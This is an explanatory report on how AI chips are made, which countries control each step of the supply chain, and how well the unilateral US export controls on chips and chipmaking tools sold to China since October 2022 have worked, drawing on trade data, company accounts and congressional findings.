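# Limits of Unilateral US Control over Semiconductor and AI Supply Chains

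## How are AI chips made, and which countries control each step?

An AI chip is a piece of silicon with billions of tiny switches, called transistors, designed to do the large amounts of multiplication needed to train and run AI models. American companies design most of the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them, in order to keep China's AI industry behind its own. But no country makes AI chips alone. Processors from Nvidia, the largest designer, are made in Taiwan with American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and are usually paired with Korean memory. The United States can forbid its own firms to sell to China, but to restrict much of the rest of the supply chain it needs the help of other governments, which have their own laws, companies to protect and views of China.

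### Export controls and licences

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software, technology or services abroad without a government licence. In the United States, exporters apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Department of Commerce. BIS considers the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. It handles "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods with possible military uses, including AI chips and chipmaking tools. The State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the present system to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act gave a permanent legal basis to powers that had previously rested on emergency legislation.

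A licence requirement can range from a formality to a prohibition, depending on how officials review applications. They may judge each application on its merits, or they may apply a presumption of denial, which means refusing it unless the applicant shows why they should not. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written in early 2023, treats a presumption of denial as effectively a ban.

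Controls also differ in whom they cover. A countrywide control applies to sales of an item to any buyer in a country, while an end-user control applies to named companies or facilities. The best-known list of these names is BIS's Entity List, which includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC, the toolmaker Naura and many other Chinese firms. The October 2022 rules put countrywide controls on the most capable AI chips and on eleven types of machine that only an advanced factory needs. For machines that work equally well on old and new chips, officials based the restrictions on what the buyer's factory made. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry (a manufacturer of chips designed by other companies), then had some plants making 14-nanometre chips and others making 28- and 55-nanometre chips. These figures name chip generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and stopped matching any physical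 dimension long ago. An American firm could sell an etching machine to a 28-nanometre plant but not, in practice, to a 14-nanometre one.

Exporters prefer the plant-by-plant approach because it allows sales that do no harm. However, it also lets some harmful sales through. A customs officer can identify a machine and its destination, but nobody at the border can tell what the factory will do with it a year after delivery, or whether the buyer on the invoice is acting for someone else.

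A unilateral control is one that a single country imposes without matching rules in other supplier countries. Coordinated controls have the same practical effect in every country that supplies the item. The main forum for coordinating controls on dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that agree on common control lists, but it is of little use here. CSIS points out that every member must consent to a new item, Russia is a member, an addition can take up to three years, and the founding text rules out measures against any particular state. So the United States wrote the October 2022 rules alone. An American official later admitted to Reuters that they "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". How much effectiveness they lose, and how quickly, depends on which countries make each product in the supply chain.

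### Design, software and materials

The first step in making an AI chip is designing its circuits. Engineers at Nvidia or AMD decide how many calculating units the chip will have, how data will move between them and how much memory the chip can access. Neither company owns a chip factory. Their value comes from their designs and from software such as Nvidia's CUDA, which AI developers have spent years building on.

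AI chips have tens of billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so designers use electronic design automation software to turn a chip's description into a physical layout, simulate it and check it against the rules of the factory that will make it. The most important vendors are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens, a German company whose chip-design software business is based in Oregon. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes American dominance in both chip design and the software behind it. The software is hard to replace because foundries and software vendors prepare each new manufacturing process together. Without the foundry's data, a designer using a rival program can lay out a chip but can't check whether the foundry will be able to make it.

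Chip production starts with a wafer, a disc of almost perfectly pure crystalline silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. Japanese firms such as Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the leading suppliers, and Japan also leads in many of the chemicals used to process wafers. These materials cost little compared with chipmaking machines, but they are hard to replace because they must be very pure and customers are cautious about switching suppliers. A trace of contamination can ruin months of output, so a factory tests a new supplier's chemical at length before using it in production.

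### Printing the circuit: immersion DUV and EUV

A factory builds a chip in layers. ASML's *Strategic report*, the opening part of the Dutch toolmaker's 2025 annual report, describes the cycle for each layer. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive substance. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, reactive gases etch away the material that the resist leaves exposed, and a beam of ions may adjust the silicon's electrical properties. The remaining resist comes off and the cycle starts again. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take hundreds of steps and up to six months.

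Lithography, which means printing circuit patterns on to a wafer with light, decides how small the features can be. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the limit:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus that light. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Once engineers have reduced k₁ as far as they can, printing smaller features requires a shorter wavelength or a larger numerical aperture.

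Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the aperture to about 1.35, while a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. With k₁ at its minimum, the formula gives a smallest feature of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography instead shortens the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres, which gives a smallest feature of about 10 nanometres even with an aperture of only 0.33. The newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55 and reach about 6 nanometres.

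A factory without EUV can still get below 36 nanometres by splitting one layer into several exposures, each printing part of the pattern. This technique, known as multiple patterning, requires more masks (the master patterns through which the machine prints) and more process steps, and it usually produces more defective chips. Making more advanced chips with immersion DUV therefore becomes increasingly expensive, but there is no hard limit. This is why debates about controls keep returning to immersion DUV, the best kind of lithography that Chinese factories have been able to buy. According to CSIS, the Dutch government stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019. Two years later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presumptively deny export licences for both EUV and immersion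 machines, to slow Chinese production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips.

EUV lithography is the chip industry's clearest chokepoint, because only ASML assembles the machines. Each machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and is directed by mirrors. Two German companies supply key parts, with Trumpf making the laser and Zeiss the mirrors. MarketsandMarkets' *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Market*, a commercial study and so a rough guide, estimates that light sources made up 53.4% of the EUV market by component in 2025. ASML's research budget reached €4.7 billion that year, and it took almost ten years to develop its 0.55-aperture machine.

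ASML itself depends on Zeiss, its only supplier of optics for both EUV and older machines. Zeiss's output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML tells its investors that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped delivering for long.

ASML competes with Japan's Nikon in immersion DUV machines and with Canon in simpler types of DUV. Still, ASML is far ahead. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, it has about 83% of the whole lithography market and shipped 131 immersion machines and 48 EUV machines in 2025.

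### Deposition, etching and inspection

The United States has no leading maker of lithography machines, but it is strong in the tools used before and after exposure. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both based in California, sell machines that deposit films, some one atomic layer at a time, and machines that etch holes and trenches far deeper than they are wide. KLA, also based in California, specialises in inspection and measurement. Optical instruments check at production speed whether each layer lines up with the one below, and slower electron-beam instruments detect individual defects. A factory introducing a new process makes many defective chips at first, and its engineers need these instruments to find out why.

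CSIS judged in 2023 that American firms were the only or dominant suppliers of several types of deposition, etching and inspection equipment, and that nearly every Chinese chip factory depended on them. A country without EUV needs more of these American tools, because multiple patterning requires extra deposition and etching for each additional pass through an immersion machine.

Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American companies in deposition and etching machines. It also leads in the tools that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it afterwards, a category that Japanese companies dominate. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first by 2025 revenue, followed by Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Three of the world's five largest toolmakers are therefore American, but the United States still cannot equip an advanced factory from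 its own suppliers.

### From the foundry to the server

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses most of these machines together in its factories to make AI processors. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year before. Samsung had 6% and SMIC 5%. TSMC's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. In *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis from the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to take 44% this year of a wider market that also includes companies making chips of their own design.

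A foundry needs practice as well as money and machines. A new process has hundreds of interacting steps, and a company learns to raise its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, by running very large numbers of wafers and correcting what goes wrong. TSMC has the most customers and so gets the most practice. Even so, Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC did, in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those chips were a laptop processor and a phone processor, though, and Counterpoint Research still sees Samsung's 2-nanometre yield as the obstacle to winning more orders. Advanced capacity is short everywhere, so a chip designer whose relationship with TSMC broke down would struggle to find room at another foundry.

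A processor also needs data, quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the AI processor to feed it. Its capacity determines how much of an AI model can stay close to the calculating units, without being spread over several processors. The memory chips themselves are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but manufacturers must thin them, stack them and run thousands of vertical connections through the pile, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. Three companies sell it in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18%. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

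Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. The journalist 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics, so they are not reported results. Which company leads hardly matters for export controls, because the South Korean government licenses both.

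Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), both sit on a thin slab of silicon whose wiring is much finer than a circuit board's. Ordinary packaging is done in many countries, including China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines and Mexico, but packaging for AI chips is concentrated in fewer places, and an AI processor can't be used without it. Zeng puts TSMC's target for CoWoS at 125,000 wafers a month, compared with 165,000 for its 3-nanometre chips, and mentions overflow orders going to other firms.

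In the last step, Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the packaged chips into servers, often in plants outside Taiwan. They mount the chips on boards, add power supplies, networking and cooling, and test the result. This takes skill and a lot of capital, but several companies can do it, and customers can switch between them.

### The materials under everything

China is weak at most of the stages described so far but very strong in some of the raw materials they depend on. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, it mines 69% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties, and refines almost 90%. It has close to a monopoly on heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which high-performance magnets need. ASML's machines use these magnets, and in early 2024 the company began preparing for Chinese restrictions on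 them. China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optics, and put export controls on both in 2023.

The table gathers the latest figures. Where no good percentage exists, it gives a judgement in words.

| Step | Main firms and their home countries | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (United States) | US firms dominant, according to the Elcano Royal Institute |
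| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States); Siemens (Germany) | Mainly US firms |
| Wafers and pure chemicals | Shin-Etsu, Sumco and others (Japan) | Japan leads, according to the Elcano Royal Institute |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss and Trumpf (Germany) | ASML 100%, according to Tom's Hardware |
| All lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | ASML about 83%, according to Tom's Hardware |
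| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Japan dominant in 2023, according to CSIS |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US firms dominant in several categories in 2023, according to CSIS |
| Inspection | KLA (United States) | US firms dominant in several categories in 2023, according to CSIS |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 75%, 6% and 5% in Q3 2026, according to Counterpoint Research |
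| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% in Q2 2026, according to Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC leads, with some orders going to rivals |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Several competing firms |
| Rare earths | Chinese mining and refining companies | 69% of mining and almost 90% of refining, according to the Elcano Royal Institute |

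### A large share is not yet a chokepoint

The right-hand column is not a ranking of power. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chain where one region holds over 65% of the world market, but most of these do not give that region leverage. If competitors with the other 35% can expand within a year or so, a ban mainly moves orders from one firm to another. Japan leads in silicon wafers, for example, but Taiwan, Germany and South Korea all have established producers.

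A chokepoint is an essential production step that very few suppliers can perform. Market share is an imperfect guide to chokepoints because it measures past sales rather than whether buyers could replace a supplier. ASML has 83% of the lithography market, but that includes many simpler machines that Nikon or Canon could supply instead. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so buyers of those have no alternative. Production would also stop without Zeiss, which a ranking of lithography suppliers would omit because it sells no lithography machines.

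AI hardware has an unusual number of chokepoints. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares it with nuclear technology, which governments have subjected to export controls for decades. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. By this measure, AI chips should be easier to control than equipment for a nuclear programme. However, the comparison does not cover which countries those few manufacturers are in, and a single supplier abroad gives leverage first to its own government.

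Some chokepoints are also weaker than they look, because rivals stay out for lack of profit. This is true of the American position in deposition, etching and inspection tools. CSIS argued in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly chosen not to challenge the Americans there, because the research would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, for a small share of the market. If US law kept American firms out of China, the incentive would change, since a newcomer could have that large market to itself. Making the sales that another country's controls forbid to its own firms is called backfilling. CSIS thought China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Nobody has tested those estimates, and the second looks too short for the most difficult machines, but it is hard to dispute that such help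 would save China time. The same analysis rated the Dutch and Japanese hold on lithography as stronger than any hold the United States had.

Export controls on chips take effect again with each new generation, because buyers want the latest chips. Chipmaking machines stay in use much longer. ASML estimates that about 95% of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a ban on new sales leaves a factory with everything it has already bought. The supplier still controls servicing, which includes maintenance, spare parts, software updates and engineering support for installed machines. ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support for this work. A government that restricts sales of new machines but not their servicing gives up part of its leverage.

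### Dependence in both directions

The supply chain is harder to divide by country than firms' home countries suggest. Micron is American, but it has long made most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. ASML is Dutch, but it has factories in Wilton, Connecticut, and San Diego, the home of Cymer, a light-source maker it bought in 2013. The American government therefore has some control over Dutch machines, because they contain American parts and because it claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with American technology. ASML tells investors that it needs licences under both Dutch and American law for EUV machines, certain immersion machines and some other products. American rules also limit the help its US-citizen employees may give to advanced Chinese factories.

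China was ASML's largest national market in 2025. Customers there accounted for 29.1% of its sales, down from 36.1% in 2024 but still more than customers in Taiwan (25.5%) or South Korea (25.0%). When the US government asks the Dutch government for tighter export rules, it is therefore asking for a measure that could reduce sales at the most valuable technology company in the Netherlands. American toolmakers have also faced the loss of Chinese sales, but because of rules their own government chose.

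The United States depends on its partners at least as much. Nvidia and AMD design chips in California but cannot make them in quantity without TSMC, which cannot run an advanced plant without ASML's machines, American etching tools and Japanese photoresist. This limits how aggressively Washington can use the parts of the supply chain it controls. It could probably cripple ASML by withholding the light sources made in San Diego, but the first factories to run short of EUV machines would be in Taiwan and South Korea, where Nvidia gets its processors and memory.

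## What happens when the United States restricts sales alone?

When American firms stop selling a machine to a Chinese factory, the factory's loss depends on how much of its supply was American and how much of that it can buy from somebody else. Suppose American firms supply a share s of a tool, and other suppliers replace a fraction b of the withheld sales. The buyer then loses:

loss = s × (1 − b)

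If American firms have 80% of the market and foreign firms can replace three quarters of their sales, the buyer goes without 20% of the machines it wanted.

A production line needs every tool, so losses at different steps do not average out. The step with the worst shortage limits the whole line:

capacity = the smallest value of 1 − s × (1 − b) at any step

The table applies this to an imaginary factory. All the numbers are invented.

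| Step | American share (s) | Fraction replaced (b) | Loss | Capacity this step allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | 60% | 90% | 6% | 94% |
| Deposition | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Inspection | 95% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Lithography | 0% | – | 0% | 100% |

Inspection alone limits the factory to about a tenth of the line it planned. If the United States lifted its bans on etching and deposition tools, American firms would regain those sales, but the factory would not make any more wafers. If a foreign company learned to make the inspection tools, and b at that step rose from 5% to 80%, capacity would increase to 81%.

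Real cases are more complicated, mainly because b changes. It is low in the first months of a ban and rises as rivals expand their factories or design new products. A substitute that works but spoils more wafers only partly replaces the American product. A ban does not affect a factory with spare machines in storage until it has used them up. If the government grants licences, American firms withhold less than their full share.

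### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Biden administration's rules of 7 October 2022 fit this logic well. According to CSIS, American technology had no foreign substitute in the eleven types of machine under countrywide control. In the test's terms, s was close to 1 and b close to 0. The rules defined advanced chips as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres and below, and NAND flash (the memory used for long-term storage) with at least 128 layers. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories in China were reviewed case by case. The Commerce Department soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean firms one-year authorisations to keep equipping their factories there.

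The same restrictions applied to components and expert advice. This helped keep b low inside China too, since a Chinese toolmaker would have to copy American machines without American parts or engineers.

The test is less encouraging for tools used to make both old and new chips, because Tokyo Electron also sells several of them and b could be high. The United States stopped its own firms from supplying these tools to advanced Chinese factories without any assurance that their Japanese competitor would stop too.

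CSIS gives two reasons why Washington moved first anyway. Chinese chipmakers were already buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, and a long negotiation would have given them more time. American officials also wanted to show allies that the United States would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

The United States still needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales too. For the eleven types of machine, foreign suppliers would replace few of the withheld American sales only as long as Dutch and Japanese firms saw no profit in competing. Lithography was a harder problem because Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99% of the world market in lithography machines in 2019, leaving the United States with almost no sales to withhold. Both governments agreed in January 2023 to join the restrictions, but they took months to write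 their own rules, and Chinese factories took advantage of the delay.

### The sales surge of 2023 and 2024

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan report published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, uses sales data the committee obtained from the five largest chip toolmakers, which together have 80–85% of the world market. Their sales to China, including servicing, reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66% from 2022, the year the US rules came out. China accounted for 39% of their revenue in 2024.

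The table breaks this down by company. Applied Materials (2025) publishes its Chinese revenue, and OpenCapital's *China — Revenue* lists the quarterly figures for earlier years. The totals for Lam and Tokyo Electron are estimated from some of their sales to particular groups of Chinese customers, which the committee reports both in dollars and as a percentage of Chinese revenue. KLA's figure is roughly what remains of the $38 billion. Tokyo Electron's 44% comes from Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), and ASML's 29% for 2023 comes from Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026). The ASML figure may cover only machines, not servicing.

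| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (US) | $7.3bn | $7.3bn | $10.1bn (37% of revenue) | $8.5bn (30%) |
| Lam Research (US) | – | about $4.4bn (26%) | about $6.3bn (42%) | – |
| KLA (US) | – | – | about $4–5bn | – |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | – | – | about $5.8bn (44%) | – |
| ASML (Netherlands) | – | 29% | about €10.2bn (36%) | about €9.5bn (29%) |
| All five | about $23bn (25%) | – | $38bn (39%) | – |

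These are the companies' own financial years, which end in different months, so the columns do not line up exactly.

The rise in sales to China was steepest at ASML, where China's share of revenue went from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin Global. ASML sent 26% of its immersion DUV machines to China in 2022 and 70% in 2024. Chinese revenue also rose at American firms, growing by about 40% at both Applied Materials and Lam between 2023 and 2024. In the first full quarter after the October 2022 rules, Applied's Chinese revenue was $1.15 billion, down from $1.99 billion a year earlier, but a year later it was $3 billion.

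Sales have since fallen, but not to their original level. China's share of Applied's revenue fell from 35% to 28% in the year to the company's third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026). Applied's quarterly revenue from China hardly changed, at about $2.5 billion, because its total revenue grew.

### What the trade statistics add

Company accounts cannot separate the effect of the controls from other changes in the chip industry. Economists at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tried to do so in *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026). They used monthly customs data from January 2017 to August 2024 for seven exporters: the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. They matched 32 product codes (17 for tools, 13 for chips and 2 for wafers) to four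 rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. Only the October 2022 and November 2023 rounds affected tools, with five of the 17 codes in each. The study covers only measures that applied to China as a whole, not controls on named companies.

A plain before-and-after comparison would mislead, because investment in chip factories rises and falls for many reasons. So the economists asked whether exports of controlled products to China grew faster than exports of the same products to other countries, and also faster than exports of uncontrolled products to China. In simplified form, their model is:

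exports = exp(β × After × China × Controlled + fixed effects)

Each of the three named terms is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise, so β applies only to exports of controlled products to China after the rules began. The fixed effects absorb lasting trade ties between two countries, changes in what each exporter can supply, and swings in trade between each pair of countries. β corresponds to a change in exports of 100 × (e^β − 1)%. For tools from all exporters except the United States, β was 0.508, a rise of 66%. The economists estimate that this rise amounts to about $11.45 billion a year more than before the rules.

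| Exporter | Tools exported to China | Chips exported to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | −22% |
| All six others together | +66% | No significant change |
| European Union | +139% | No significant change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | No clear change |
| South Korea, Malaysia | No significant change | No significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

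The effect on tools grew slowly, became clear about eight months after a rule began, and lasted to the end of the data. It was 28% for the October 2022 rules and 74% for the November 2023 rules. Using a standard assumption about how strongly trade responds to price, Bonnet and colleagues calculate that American chipmakers lost as much as they would have from an export tax of about 4%, while foreign toolmakers gained as much as they would have from a 13% subsidy.

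The paper concludes that unilateral controls helped America's competitors and that coordination would work better. The direction of the effect is believable, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. In a stricter version of the model that allows for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of products, β for foreign tools falls from 0.508 to 0.313, which still corresponds to a 37% rise. Even this version cannot fully rule out that the rise came from a Chinese building boom that happened to need the controlled tools most. Customs data also record where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the factory. Applied Materials and KLA both build machines in Singapore, so part of Singapore's gain probably went to American companies.

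The American result matters most for the substitution test. If foreign firms had taken a large amount of business from American toolmakers, American tool exports to China should have dropped. The central estimate is a 19% rise, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 5%. A product code can include many tools besides the eleven controlled types, so exports of the controlled types could have collapsed without the total falling. But for tools in general, the United States withheld much less than people would expect from the term "export controls".

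Some of the same American rules covered Russia, and the study found that other countries' exports there fell by more than 99% for controlled tools and about 93% for controlled chips. Bonnet and colleagues warn against crediting the American controls, because Western governments were imposing sanctions together after the invasion of Ukraine. That warning is fair, but the joint sanctions also make Russia a useful comparison, because the same exporters that increased their tool sales to China almost stopped selling to Russia when their own governments told them to.

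### Sales to restricted companies

The Select Committee tracked sales to "restricted" Chinese companies using the toolmakers' records, which, unlike customs records, name the buyer. It counted a company as restricted if it was on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment or a Pentagon list of companies with military ties. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were on one of these lists at the time, 56% less than in 2022. ASML sold $2.98 billion to such companies and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, and their combined sales had more than tripled since 2022.

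The committee concluded that American rules had put American firms at a disadvantage, because Dutch and Japanese firms could sell billions of dollars of tools to customers that American firms had to refuse. It wanted the US government to use both incentives and pressure to get its allies to match its rules, and it argued that the toolmakers could afford the tighter rules. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, had said that without China "the fabs would be built somewhere else". The committee did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

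The contrast between American and foreign firms is real, but the tripling overstates how much foreign firms changed their behaviour, because the lists grew during the period. The memory maker YMTC went on the Entity List in December 2022, so an order from YMTC would count as an unrestricted sale in summer 2022 and a restricted one in summer 2023. A foreign toolmaker could have kept selling the same machines to the same customers and still shown a rise in restricted sales.

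American firms also sold a great deal to companies that had not been listed yet. Companies already on a list accounted for 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7% in 2024, while the share from all companies on a list by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%. The committee suspects that Lam moved sales from listed companies to substitutes doing the same work, several of them linked to Huawei. If so, the replacement supplier in the substitution test was sometimes the same American firm, selling to a customer that had not been listed yet.

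Sales also sometimes continued after a company was put on the Entity List. SMIC was added in December 2020, but licence applications faced a presumption of denial only for equipment that a factory needs exclusively for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22. The committee thinks the approved machines were very probably for making older chips.

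### Backfilling or stockpiling?

The surge has two common explanations. Foreign firms may have backfilled for American ones, or Chinese factories may have stockpiled tools because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to follow the United States. Backfilling should lower American sales and raise foreign sales of similar tools for as long as the rules last. Stockpiling should raise sales at every supplier, especially of tools that seem likely to be banned next, and a slump should follow.

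Backfilling doesn't easily explain the lithography figures, because ASML had no American rival whose orders it could take over. China's purchases from ASML also changed with the rules. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's best immersion machines throughout China, and sales of two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i, which the rules still allowed most factories to buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The committee points out that a factory can use this model to make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. The growth at Applied and Lam is also hard to reconcile with the idea that foreign companies took the Americans' business.

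Stockpiling cannot be the whole explanation either, because the slump has been mild. ASML's Chinese sales fell by only about 7% in 2025, and Applied's by 16%. China was building many new factories for older chips, with government money promised long before October 2022. Toolmakers also had machines to spare, because exports of tools to the rest of the world had been falling since the second half of 2022. Some of ASML's deliveries in 2023 filled a backlog of earlier orders, which would have existed without stockpiling. Zacks, an investment research firm, attributes the 2025 fall to export restrictions and to demand returning to normal after heavy purchases of DUV machines.

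Foreign suppliers replaced some American sales, mostly at companies that American firms could no longer supply. In November 2025 the chief executive of Applied Materials, Gary Dickerson, complained that foreign competitors could still sell to such customers. He has an interest in saying so, but the committee's data support his claim. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that restrictions closed about 10% of the Chinese market to Applied in its 2024 financial year and more than twice that share in 2025.

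In the same data, American toolmakers' sales to restricted companies fell by about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024. Tokyo Electron, their closest foreign competitor, sold $1.23 billion of equipment to restricted companies in 2024. That could have replaced all the sales the Americans lost, although some of it was surely resist-coating tools, which American companies had rarely sold there. But China's purchases from the five toolmakers rose by about $15 billion over the same period. Even if every machine Tokyo Electron sold to a restricted company replaced an American one, that would explain only about 8% of the rise. Most of the rise must have come from stockpiling and new factories.

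The delay before allies followed therefore weakened the US restrictions more than foreign competition did, at least in the first two years. When a country acts alone and then asks its allies to follow, the buyer learns what to buy before the allies' restrictions begin. The machines that arrived in 2023 and 2024 will work for many years, regardless of what the Netherlands and Japan have restricted since.

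China has not yet become a large producer of advanced chips. The Select Committee found that its advanced logic capacity has grown only a little since 2020. The committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, when American companies were expected to install over 14 million AI chips in the United States. Another estimate put Huawei's output at 800,000, partly because it had stockpiled memory, but that is still a small fraction of the American number. The substitution test predicts this result if a few irreplaceable tools are missing. However, the effect of lacking the eleven American tool types can't be separated from the effect of lacking EUV machines, which the Dutch government withheld.

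### Satellites after 1999

CSIS had also worried that foreign firms, once established in China, would compete with American firms everywhere. Two or three years of sales figures are not enough to rule this out. The record for commercial satellites is longer.

In the 1990s, American companies often launched satellites on Chinese rockets. After several launches failed, a congressional investigation concluded that two American manufacturers had given China information that could improve its missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list from March 1999. American firms then needed arms-export licences even to sell a satellite to a European operator, while European manufacturers faced no equivalent rule at home. The French manufacturer Alcatel designed a satellite without controlled American parts, and customers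 began launching satellites of this design on Chinese rockets in 2005.

A widely quoted estimate puts the average American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83% before 1999 and about 50% by the mid-2000s. The controls probably caused only part of this decline. European manufacturers were improving anyway, and the collapse of the telecoms boom cut demand. The industry also sells so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can shift the percentages. Still, Congress accepted that the policy had gone too far. A law signed in January 2013 allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's list, though not for export to China.

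American satellite makers had a large s, but b was also high, because Europe already had capable manufacturers and needed only a few years to design out the American parts. Foreign firms would start much further behind in the eleven tool types. The satellite rules also burdened sales to friendly countries, which gave customers everywhere a reason to prefer a European supplier. The October 2022 rules avoid this harm, so a toolmaker that removed its American parts would gain mainly in China. But China provided 39% of the five big toolmakers' revenue in 2024, so that gain alone may be enough to make them try.

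## How does US law reach goods made abroad?

The satellite maker Alcatel avoided American export law by building its product without controlled American parts. A maker of chip tools would find that much harder today. Since December 2024, the United States has claimed authority over some foreign-made tools because of the ordinary chips inside them, even if those chips were also made abroad.

The relevant law is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act. Part 734, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, lists the grounds on which an item is "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether the seller needs a licence depends separately on the item, the destination and the buyer. The exemptions that allies won in 2024 depend on this distinction.

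### American goods, parts and people

The EAR apply to everything physically in the United States, even goods in transit between two other countries, and to every item of US origin, wherever it is. If a Dutch company buys an American laser and later sends it to China, BIS can require a licence for this "re-export", just as it could if the laser were shipped from the United States.

The de minimis rule deals with American parts inside a foreign product. It compares two values:

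US share = value of controlled US parts / value of the finished product

For most destinations, including China, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made product if "controlled" American parts make up more than 25% of its value. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. The BIS *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled parts as those that would need a licence, or a formal exception from one, if sent to the same destination by themselves. Suppose a €60 million machine contains €18 million of American parts, of which €6 million would need a licence for China. The controlled share is 10%, so BIS has no jurisdiction on this ground, even though American parts make up 30% of the machine's value.

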